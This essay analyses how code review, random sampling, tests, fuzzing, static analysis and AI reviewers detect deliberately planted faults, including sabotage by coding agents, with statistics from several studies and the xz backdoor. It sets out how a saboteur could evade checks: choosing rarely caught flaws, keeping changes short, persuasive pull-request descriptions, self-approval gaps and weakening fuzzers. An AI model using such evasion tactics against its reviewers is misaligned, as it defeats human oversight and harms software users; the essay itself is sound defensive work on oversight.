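In some respects, the experiments probably underestimate what a good team can do. The participants in the two online studies were volunteers who didn't know the code and couldn't ask its author questions. They had little at stake, since the researchers promised only a five-dollar charity donation for each completed session. A developer who has worked on the same program for years would notice some things that an outsider can't, such as a change to a file unrelated to the stated task.

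In other respects, the conditions made the reviewers' task easier. The changes were short, and every one contained a vulnerability, which is far from true in ordinary review. Most importantly, the flaws came from public lists of common weaknesses, and the researchers aimed for ones that were neither trivial nor very hard to find.

A saboteur would choose the kind of flaw that reviewers find least often, which in the 2021 experiment was the unchecked number. Even if reviewers read every change, this flaw would escape with probability 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, compared with an average of 0.57 for the two flaws tested. Nobody had refined the unchecked number by trying it out on reviewers, so a saboteur who did might find a flaw that escapes more often.

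None of these experiments measured how often people find planted faults in AI-written code, where the rate could be higher or lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research that found many accidental flaws in such code. In one test, 45% of samples from AI models failed security checks. In a survey of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools, 12.1% of the Python files had at least one weakness that a scanner could detect. Frequent flaws might keep reviewers alert. But if a reviewer has already corrected several careless mistakes in a change, a planted flaw will look like another one, and the reviewer will fix it without having a reason to search the rest of the code for other planted flaws.

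### Why people miss what they rarely see

Planted faults are likely to be very rare among all the changes an organisation reviews, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see in the last condition. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

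People who seldom find anything seem to give up the search sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find. Wanting stronger evidence is quite reasonable. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a planted fault, and a reviewer raises the alarm on half of the planted faults and on 1% of the harmless changes. Over 10,000 changes, the reviewer raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.5 true ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is right.

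Where deliberately hidden faults are rare, a reviewer learns from experience that a suspicious line nearly always has an innocent explanation. Each false alarm also delays a colleague's work. If the reviewer responds by cutting false alarms by 90%, they will also miss some real faults they would have caught before, and nobody will notice for years because there are so few to find.

Attention also declines with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators' work, asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Their performance fell noticeably within the first half hour of a two-hour session. Later research found similar declines in many monitoring tasks, especially when signals were rare and hard to distinguish from the background.

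Code review differs from these visual search tasks. A volunteer in a visual search takes perhaps a few seconds over each image and knows what the object looks like, while a code reviewer takes minutes or hours, has to understand the text, and may not know what a fault would look like. Some misses in visual search are also just hasty answers. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the prevalence effect largely disappeared in their experiment when volunteers could correct their last response, although Wolfe's group still found it with more difficult images. Hasty answers should matter less in code review because a reviewer can always go back.

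The change in how much evidence people demand probably carries over to code review, because it depends on what they expect and not on the kind of material. The 2021 code-review experiment is consistent with this, since some participants had already seen a flaw but reported it only after they heard that there was one. But the warning also changed what people were looking for, and the researchers didn't vary how often flaws occurred. There is a good argument that reviewers will miss more planted faults as these become rarer, but the 30% from the baggage task shouldn't be used as a miss rate for code.

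Prevalence also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Ordinary bugs are common, so a reviewer looking for them finds enough to stay interested and may be more likely to notice a planted fault that resembles one. That attention may help less with a secret login password, which doesn't resemble anything the reviewer normally finds.

### When a tool has already passed the change

By the time a person reviews a pull request, automated tests have usually passed and an AI reviewer may have approved it, which affects how carefully the person reads. Psychologists distinguish complacency, in which people monitor a process less closely because a machine usually handles it well, from automation bias, in which they let the machine's output replace their own judgement. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine didn't report and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

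Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010, most of it on tasks such as flying and process control. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone didn't cure complacency, and training, instructions and working in teams didn't prevent automation bias. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, as developers normally do when they have code to review and their own to write.

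Something similar seems to happen with AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites earlier work which found that developers trust such code too much, skip critical review, and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. Trust in another AI system that checked the code would add to this trust in the system that wrote it.

Adding an AI reviewer can let fewer accidental faults through but more planted ones. Suppose a person working alone finds 40% of all faults. The organisation then adds an AI reviewer that finds half of the accidental ones, and the person, reassured by its approval, now finds only 20% of what is left. The share of accidental faults that escape falls from 60% to 40% (0.5 × 0.8). But if a saboteur has made sure that the AI reviewer won't object to his fault, his chance of getting it past the person rises from 60% to 80%.

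The organisation would see fewer bugs and conclude, correctly, that the new tool works, but it would have no comparable record of planted faults. One way to avoid this is to have reviewers read the change before they see the tool's results. Reviewers would then spend time on flaws that the tool finds anyway, so this is probably worth doing only for the most sensitive code.

### Whether more readers solve the problem

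If one reader misses a fault, another might find it. When k readers work independently and each finds a given fault with probability d, all of them miss it with probability

(1 − d)ᵏ

If each reader independently has a 50% chance of finding any given fault (d = 0.5), two readers together miss a quarter of all faults, three miss an eighth, and five miss about 3%. Adding readers seems an easy way to make review reliable, although it multiplies the work.

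However, colleagues may all miss the same faults. Suppose that nobody in the organisation can see 30% of the faults, perhaps because they involve an encryption method that nobody there understands. A reader who finds half of all faults must then find 0.5/0.7 ≈ 71% of the rest, and k such readers together miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29ᵏ of all faults.

| Readers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
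|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 13% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

Hiring more than two readers is almost useless. A single reader performs equally well in both columns, so the organisation can't discover the blind spot by testing readers one at a time and has to compare which faults they miss.

This matters even when no fault is completely invisible. If half of all faults were as easy to find as the SQL injection in the 2021 first-review results, and half were as hard as the unchecked number, the average detection rate would be 43%. Using that average, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 18% for three readers, but they would miss 27% because the hard faults are hard for all three. If a saboteur planted only hard faults, three readers would miss 49%, and it would take 13 readers to bring the figure below 5%.

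The 2022 experiment suggests that giving readers a security instruction is cheaper than adding more readers. At the detection rates for the password in the log, five readers with the instruction would all miss it less than 5% of the time. Without the instruction, it would take 98 readers to get below 5%. That number rests on one success among 33 people, which is very weak evidence, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Even so, adding uninstructed readers seems very unlikely to be the better use of money.

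Both calculations treat the readers as random draws from the participants, but the members of a real team are more alike than that. If the whole team worked at the bank that sends out warnings about passwords in logs, most of them might have caught the flaw. Members of a team elsewhere who had all learned the trade from one another might all have missed it. Readers who know about each other may also be less careful, since each can assume the other is checking the difficult part.

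### Linus's law and the Chromium data

The best-known argument for having many people read code comes from open-source software, which anyone may read. The programmer and writer Eric Raymond stated it as a principle, which he named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) quotes it as "many eyes make all bugs shallow". The idea is that if enough people with different backgrounds look at a problem, what puzzles one person will be obvious to another.

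The idea that bugs get found when many people can read the code is plausible for ordinary bugs, because users run into them, complain, and so direct attention to the right part of the program. Critics reply that being allowed to read the code doesn't mean that anyone does, and that few of those who do are looking for security flaws. A planted fault that lies dormant also produces no complaints to direct readers to it.

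Meneely and colleagues tested the principle on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

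Developers may well ask more colleagues to review complicated or sensitive code, which would have more vulnerabilities however many people read it. File size is only a rough measure of how complicated or sensitive code is. The result therefore doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm, but it does suggest that counting reviewers is a poor way to judge how safe a file is.

Other evidence is more favourable to review. Braz and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked more reviews and more reviewers to better security, and one study of over three thousand open-source projects that concluded code review reduces security bugs. These findings are compatible with the Chromium result if review helps on average but the number of reviewers matters less than what they know and look for. Braz and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible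 security flaws. Adding a reviewer who comments on naming and structure wouldn't do much to catch a planted fault.

Reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's related operating-system project, were also less likely to identify a vulnerability when the change was spread over more directories, the folders that divide up a program's files. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) found this when they studied why reviewers had missed some vulnerabilities, according to a summary in *Empirical analysis of security related code reviews in npm packages*. This is again a correlation, but an obvious explanation is that the more places a change touches, the more the reader has to keep in mind to see how the parts work together. Practitioners in the survey by Braz and Bacchelli likewise said they had trouble spotting interactions between distant parts of the code that could affect security.

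On this evidence, an organisation that can assign a second reader to important changes should choose one with experience of real vulnerabilities and different training from the first. The two should read separately before comparing notes, because a reader who has seen a colleague's approval is no longer independent.

### Pressure on the reviewer

Reviewers have to act on their doubts as well as notice faults, and someone who wants a change accepted can try to influence them. In the xz case, accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress until the volunteer who ran the project shared control with a helpful newcomer, who later released the backdoor.

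An August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described a maintainer who rejected harmful code despite pressure from false identities. One successful attempt to pressure a reviewer and one failed one are weak evidence of how often reviewers give in, but they suggest that a reviewer who is able and willing to refuse can stop an attack that depends on wearing him down.

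AI systems could make the pressure easier to apply and more effective. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A coding agent usually writes the description of its own pull request, and it can answer every objection immediately, at length and without getting tired. The comparison is limited because the study didn't involve code. A reviewer can check a claim about a program against the program itself, whereas somebody deciding about a donation has less to go on. But this protection depends on how well the reviewer checks, and a convincing explanation gives a busy reviewer a reason to skip checking.

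Even without an attacker, ordinary working conditions discourage reviewers from blocking suspicious changes. Of the 182 practitioners in the survey by Braz and Bacchelli, 126 worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, but 122 said they got no recognition for secure reviews. A reviewer who blocks a change on suspicion annoys its author and may delay a release, and the suspicion will nearly always turn out to be wrong.

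An organisation can control some of this. It can have reviewers read the code before the author's explanation, so that they first form their own view of what it does. It can let them reject a change they don't understand without proving it harmful, and require the author to explain or simplify it. It can also have someone who isn't responsible for the deadline decide whether a doubt is serious enough to justify missing it.

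## How much output people can review, and how the scarce effort is divided

Reviewers can only find faults in the changes they read. In the experiments on hidden faults, all the participants read the flawed code because the researchers had asked them to. At work, reviewers also have their own code to write, and AI systems have made the queue of other people's code to review much longer.

### One company after its output tripled

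The most detailed record of this is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

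The engineers nearly doubled their output in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
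| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7) even though their share fell. This increase was roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9). The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

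The company kept up mainly by letting changes bypass its reviewers. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of changes that received human review comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That cutoff peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, the cutoff peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them went through this slower review.

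Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The study covers one company with unusually generous tool budgets, so volume may have risen less elsewhere.

### Why flat revert rates say little about planted faults

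He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had dropped and found none. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The researchers treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents.

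The evidence is much weaker for planted faults, because reverts, like Google's rollbacks, leave out any fault that nobody has noticed. Even a serious sabotage campaign in which the company caught every attempt could have left the trend looking flat. If engineers had found and reverted 20 planted faults, that would have added 20 pull requests to 196,212, or about 0.01%.

If only reviews with comments involve real reading, and those reviewers find half of the planted faults in what they read, the escape formula gives a catch rate of about 20% at the earlier coverage of 39%. At 21% coverage, people would catch only 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 10% of planted faults, and about nine in ten would escape.

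Reviewers can also approve silently because they read carefully and had no objections. If every human review counts, the share caught is 34%, down from about 45%. But a detection rate of one half is generous. Uninstructed participants in the 2021 experiment found the unchecked number only 21% of the time, and at that rate commented reviews would catch about 4% of planted faults. These figures exclude anything the AI reviewers catch.

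### Agent-written changes in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 20,621, or 61%. Of the remaining 12,975, AI agents alone reviewed 58.77%, people alone reviewed 10.14%, and people and agents together reviewed 31.09%. People therefore visibly took part in about 16% of all the pull requests. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an AI agent rather than review in the usual sense.

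These figures probably overstate how much code went unread. Maintainers, the people who run a project, may read a change without leaving a trace, and Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved silently.

AI authorship doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low numbers either. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

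The situation may also have improved since the sample ended in the summer of 2025. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public projects and found that, among agent-written pull requests that maintainers merged, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. That is also the usual level for human-written pull requests.

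This is the opposite of the trend at the company in He and colleagues' study. One reason may be that maintainers of public projects receive code from strangers and have learned to distrust it, whereas the company's engineers were reviewing code from colleagues who had a target to meet. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse when the analysis uses different but equally defensible choices. The safest conclusion seems to be that coverage varies a lot between organisations and each has to measure its own.

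### What the extra load does to reviewers

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed another 2,590 there in the summer of 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace, and 22% found it easier. Forty-seven percent said reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

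Respondents who used AI tools for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use them.

Reviewers used to save time by reading code less closely when a colleague with a good record had written it, but they can no longer tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or understood. One interviewee said, "now it's like every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny". Losing this shortcut helps somewhat against planted faults, because a dishonest insider relies on that kind of trust.

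*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A contributor can now produce a change in minutes and leave a stranger to judge its quality. Many reviewers respond by setting conditions for AI-written changes, with 67% wanting the automated tests to pass and 57% wanting a clear description before they start. Respondents are also more likely to postpone or skip a review if the description is vague (65%) or if the change is very large and the author hasn't split it up (51%).

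Such conditions save reviewers from wasting time on careless submissions. They do little to stop a planted fault, because a coding agent can easily supply a clear description, a small change and passing tests.

### How fast people can read code

A common rule of thumb is that a reviewer can read 200 to 400 lines of code an hour. Michael Fagan's inspection teams at IBM in the 1970s covered roughly 100 to 150. The Personal Software Process, a training method for programmers, later recommended a maximum of 200. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk tested that limit in 2009 on data from the method's courses, and found that people who checked their own code at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects.

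The range of 200 to 400 lines comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco, carried out by SmartBear, which sells code review software. SmartBear originally recommended the range as a limit on how much code to put into one review. For speed, it recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour. It also advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, which, combined with the size limit, gives roughly the hourly figure used today.

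The evidence for these numbers is modest. SmartBear measured how many defects reviewers reported per thousand lines but could not know how many they missed. Both studies covered ordinary defects in human-written code. Searching for a well-hidden backdoor may take much longer, so 200 to 400 lines an hour is best treated as an upper limit on useful speed.

By a rough estimate, carefully reading all changed code went from manageable to barely possible between early 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the average developer at He and colleagues' company went from changing 5,246 lines a month to 12,505. If each developer had to read one colleague's output at 200 to 400 lines an hour, that would take 3 to 6 hours a week at the earlier volume and 7 to 14 at the later one. Newman and colleagues' median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. The estimate combines data from two companies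 and includes some lines in machine-generated files that nobody needs to read.

Some AI projects are far beyond that point. In July 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in another programming language. The rewrite covered 535,496 lines of source and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading that much at 200 to 400 lines an hour takes roughly 1,340 to 2,680 hours, so one person reading 40 hours a week would need between 33 and 67 weeks. To read it all in 11 eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 6,100 lines an hour, or 100 a minute. A team of 15 to 30 people could have read it in the same time if they did nothing else and could concentrate for eight hours a day.

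A port is easier to check than most projects because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same inputs. But this comparison is unlikely to reveal a fault with a secret trigger.

### Ranking changes by possible damage

If reviewers can't read everything, they have to choose what to read, and many already do so informally. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% of those who answered the relevant question had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% assessed risk to decide how much attention the change needed.

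More systematically, reviewers can estimate how much damage a fault in each change could do and read the most dangerous changes first. A bank might review changes to login, payments, encryption keys and build scripts first, and spelling corrections on its help pages last.

Reviewers' instincts are broadly consistent with this. Rahman and colleagues asked which changes people would probably accept without further explanation if the automated tests passed. For a low-risk cleanup, 86% would accept a human-written change and 74% an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 52% would accept a human-written change and 20% an AI-written one. The question about AI-written changes always came second and mentioned a human explanation, so authorship alone may matter less than these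 gaps suggest.

Reviewers who rank changes by their labels can be misled, because the author usually chooses the label. In the xz case, the attacker stored the harmful code in files that looked like test data. xz is a compression tool, but the backdoor targeted the program that handles remote logins on some Linux systems. A reviewer who ranked changes by file type or the project's purpose would have put these files near the bottom.

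Sorting changes by their descriptions is unreliable even when the descriptions are honest. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, and Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, both searched 33,596 agent-written pull requests for ones related to security. Both groups started with keywords, then one checked the results by hand and the other used an AI model. Siddiq's group ended up with 1,293 pull requests and Rabbi's with 675.

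Changes that are clearly about security seem to get more attention. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged them less often and took longer over them. But rejection depended more on how complex and wordy a pull request was than on whether it mentioned a security topic, which would favour a saboteur who keeps the change short and simple. Extra attention also has limited effect. Rabbi and colleagues ran a scanner on their 675 pull requests and found that 104 introduced at least one possible weakness, though some of the findings may have been false alarms. Maintainers still merged many of the 104.

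A better way to rank changes is by what the changed code can access when it runs, such as stored passwords, the network or the build process. But all parts of a typical program run with the same permissions, so a function that formats dates can often read the passwords too. Ranking works much better if engineers first divide the program into parts and give each only the access it needs.

### A second approver

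Many organisations require two people to approve sensitive changes. If reviewers' hours are limited, every second reading takes the place of a first reading of something else. When a reader finds a planted fault with probability d, the second reader adds only

d(1 − d)

because he helps only if the first reader missed the fault. With d = 0.5, the first reading catches 50% of faults and the second another 25%. A second reading is therefore worth its cost only if the change is at least twice as dangerous as the one that goes unread instead, where danger means the probability of a fault multiplied by the damage it would do. If neither reader can see 30% of the faults, as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the second reading adds only 14 percentage points, and the change has to be about three and a half times as dangerous.

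However, requiring a second approver is also useful because a dishonest employee who can approve changes then needs an accomplice, no matter how well or badly his colleagues read them.

Most organisations don't let authors approve their own changes, but coding agents have opened a gap in this protection. If an organisation regards the agent as the author, the engineer who gave it the task can approve the result, so an insider could ask for a backdoor and approve it without anybody else looking. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Organisations can close the gap by treating whoever requested a change as one of its authors. This adds no reading time if they already require one independent reader.

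### Random sampling

A random choice, unlike a ranking, gives an attacker nothing to plan around. Suppose that N changes include K bad ones, and a reviewer reads n changes chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad change is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only harmless changes. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula.

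If one of 1,000 changes is bad, a random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. If 20 are bad, the chance of including at least one rises to about 88%. Sampling therefore works well against someone who attacks repeatedly, but poorly when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The reader also has to recognise the fault. If they recognise only half of the faults they read, the chance of catching at least one of the twenty falls from 88% to about 64%. At the 21% detection rate for the unchecked number, the chance is about 35%. It may therefore be better to read a small sample slowly, or give it to a specialist, than to skim a large one.

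A sample with no bad changes is weaker evidence of overall quality than it seems. If 28 of 1,000 changes were bad, a reviewer who read 100 of the 1,000 at random and never missed a fault would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

The organisation should draw the sample only after authors can no longer alter their changes, and neither the author nor the coding agent should be able to predict which changes will be selected. Reviewers must also read every change selected. If they can swap a long, tedious change for an easier one, an author or agent could hide a problem in a long, tedious one.

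Random sampling and ranking work well together. Suppose staff have time for 200 readings a month, 100 of the 1,000 changes affect sensitive parts of the program, and a reader finds half of the planted faults.

| Use of 200 readings | Chance of catching a fault in a sensitive change | Chance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 200 changes at random | 10% | 10% |
| Every sensitive change once, 100 others at random | 50% | about 6% |
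| Every sensitive change twice | 75% | 0% |

Reading every sensitive change once and sampling the rest is probably the best of these options for most organisations. Spending all the review time on sensitive changes, so that two people read each one, protects those changes better, at least if the two readers don't share blind spots. But an attacker who can disguise a sensitive change as a harmless one then faces no human check.

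### Seeded faults

All these calculations need a detection rate, and most organisations don't know theirs. They can measure it by planting harmless copies of faults and counting how many their reviewers report. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding faults this way for software testing in the early 1970s. Airports do something similar with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it.

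If an organisation seeds 40 faults and reviewers find 10, the estimated detection rate is 25%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 40%, but it still excludes a rate of 50%. With 21% coverage, as at He and colleagues' company, a 25% detection rate would mean that reviewers catch about 5% of all planted faults.

Seeding can also make reviewers more attentive, because it makes faults less rare. The measured detection rate may then be higher than the rate before seeding began, so the organisation would have to keep seeding for the figure to stay accurate.

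The harder problem is whether the seeds resemble real planted faults. An engineer who has to write 40 of them will probably use well-known types of flaw, whereas a saboteur chooses the type reviewers find least often. Suppose half the seeds are of a familiar type, which reviewers find 50% of the time, and half are of a type they never find. Reviewers then find 25% of the seeds overall, but they miss the saboteur's fault every time because it is of the second type.

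Results for each type of fault are therefore more useful than an average, but they require many more seeded faults. If reviewers find none of ten seeded faults of one type, their true detection rate for that type could still be as high as 26%, because reviewers with that rate would miss all ten about 5% of the time.

Seeds are more realistic if the people who write them have a saboteur's advantages. They could know the checks, test several versions on colleagues who won't review the real change, and earn a bonus for each seed that gets through. An AI model could also write seeds, though letting it practise on the organisation's reviewers may be unwise. Even good seeds can't represent a method of sabotage that nobody in the organisation has thought of, so the measured detection rate is probably best treated as an upper limit.

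Somebody has to keep a list of the seeded flaws and block them before release, or they could end up in the product. Reviewers should also agree to seeding in advance, without knowing when the seeds will come. For research published in 2021, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to Linux maintainers without telling them about the flaws. When this became widely known, a leading maintainer banned the university from contributing, and volunteers had to recheck many of its earlier changes.

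### Requiring human review or forbidding it

Organisations have responded to the shortage of reviewers in opposite ways. OWASP and Debian require human review, citing security and the need for human responsibility, according to Newman and colleagues. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, forbids it. Formal AI policies are still uncommon in public projects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found them in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

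The case for StrongDM's rule is that people can't read code as fast as AI systems write it. If an organisation requires more reading than its staff have time for, they will approve changes unread, and its records will list reviews that didn't happen. Engineers may do more good by spending those hours describing exactly what the software should do and testing whether it does. Tests run on every change, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

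One argument for requiring human review is that somebody should understand the code when it fails and answer for having let it through. Another is that poisoned training data or a prompt injection could affect the code, the tests and the reviews at once if AI systems write all three, and a person is less likely to fail in the same way. This matters more for Debian than for most organisations because so many people install its software without checking it themselves.

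StrongDM's ban on human review could work for accidental faults if its tests are good enough, but it rules out the reviews that are most useful against planted faults, those of sensitive code. Reviewers who spread their effort over everything may catch only one planted fault in ten, but in the example above they caught half of those in sensitive code by reading all of that code once. Requiring a review of every change also has problems, because it uses much of the available time on changes that could do little harm, and reviewers can comply by approving without comment.

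He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

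## Tests, scanners and AI systems as reviewers

Automated checks can run on every change, so their coverage is close to 1 and the escape probability depends almost entirely on their detection rate. At the company whose output tripled, AI systems were reviewing about 84% of pull requests by the end of the study. But a check can only find faults that affect what it measures, so a saboteur will prefer faults that leave those measurements unchanged.

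### Tests and fuzzing

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the accounting service with the broken download, an engineer might request a 5,000-line report and count the lines in the file. Most functions have too many possible inputs to test them all, so only a proof can cover every one. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million a second.

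Testers therefore pick inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as zero, negative numbers and very large ones. This catches some faults that readers miss. A test with a negative amount would expose the unchecked number that 79% of reviewers overlooked. Tests are bad at catching added behaviour. Most check only that the program does what it should, so a login routine that also accepts a secret second password would pass.

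Testers can look for added behaviour indirectly by recording which lines the tests execute. Code that lets someone in with a secret password, for example, probably includes a line that no test has run. Many harmless lines also never run during tests, such as those that handle a full disk, but the unexecuted lines are a sensible place for a reviewer with little time to start.

Coding agents often write the tests as well as the code. If an agent has misunderstood the task, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and an agent that plants a fault has no reason to write a test that would find it. An organisation can instead have a person or another AI system write the tests from the requirements.

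Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash or hang. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that get further. Suppose a program only accepts files that begin with eight particular bytes. A random guess has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of being right. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that can detect each correct byte needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses.

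A fuzzer can't find a password this way, because login programs normally compare scrambled versions, so a nearly correct guess gets no further than a wrong one. Even the right password would log the fuzzer in rather than cause a crash. Fuzzing is therefore good at finding memory errors, planted or not, but poor at finding faults in a program's logic unless engineers add a condition to check (for example, that nobody reaches an account page without a password from the user database).

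An attacker may also be able to weaken the check itself. In 2023, probably to avoid discovery, the xz attacker got Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects to switch off a feature that the backdoor later used. Changes to tests, fuzzers and scanner settings deserve at least as much review as changes to the program.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it and reports passages that match a set of rules. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that they repeatedly target the same well-known problems, such as SQL injection. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have found even one exploitable vulnerability.

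In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested three popular analysers on 20,000 cases from 1,116 open-source projects. Half were versions of a program with a known vulnerability, and half were repaired versions. A case counted as flagged if the analyser reported any relevant problem in the files the repair affected.

| Analyser | Vulnerable cases flagged | Repaired cases flagged |
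|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Of the seven versions and configurations tested, only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than repaired code. This is a harsh test, because a file can contain other defects that the repair left alone, and an alarm about one of those would be correct. Still, an alarm somewhere in a file was almost no evidence that the file contained the known vulnerability.

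The scanners missed some vulnerabilities because they had no rule for them, and others because they never processed the relevant code. About 79% of the Semgrep cases involved parsing errors or timeouts, although every run reported success. An organisation that records only that a scan passed may not know how much code the scan covered.

A scanner's overall pass rate can also be close to that of human reviewers even when the scanner is wrong about individual samples. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers checked AI-written samples by hand and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%. Both tools missed a substantial fraction of the vulnerabilities the researchers had found, and they often reported other kinds of problem instead.

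General-purpose rules can't capture what a particular company considers wrong, such as a negative number of holidays. A company can write its own rules, such as requiring every function that changes a balance to check the user's permission first. If it keeps these rules private, a saboteur can't test his code against them as he can against a public scanner.

### How many vulnerabilities AI reviewers find

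An AI reviewer can compare what the code does with its stated purpose and with the rest of the program, so it might flag a login routine that has a second way in, though this isn't guaranteed.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real changes that accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model received the change, its description and the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. Another AI model graded the reviews and gave credit only for a correct explanation of the cause. The best four models found 74.0% to 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, with no significant difference between them, and the weakest found 32.5%.

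If an organisation ran one of the best four on every change and got the same results, it would miss about a quarter of such vulnerabilities. By the rough estimate in the previous section, human review misses about nine in ten planted faults at a company where people comment on 21% of changes. The two figures describe different kinds of fault, but most of the gap comes from the share of changes covered. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best four, took 1.4 minutes per change at an estimated cost of 44 cents.

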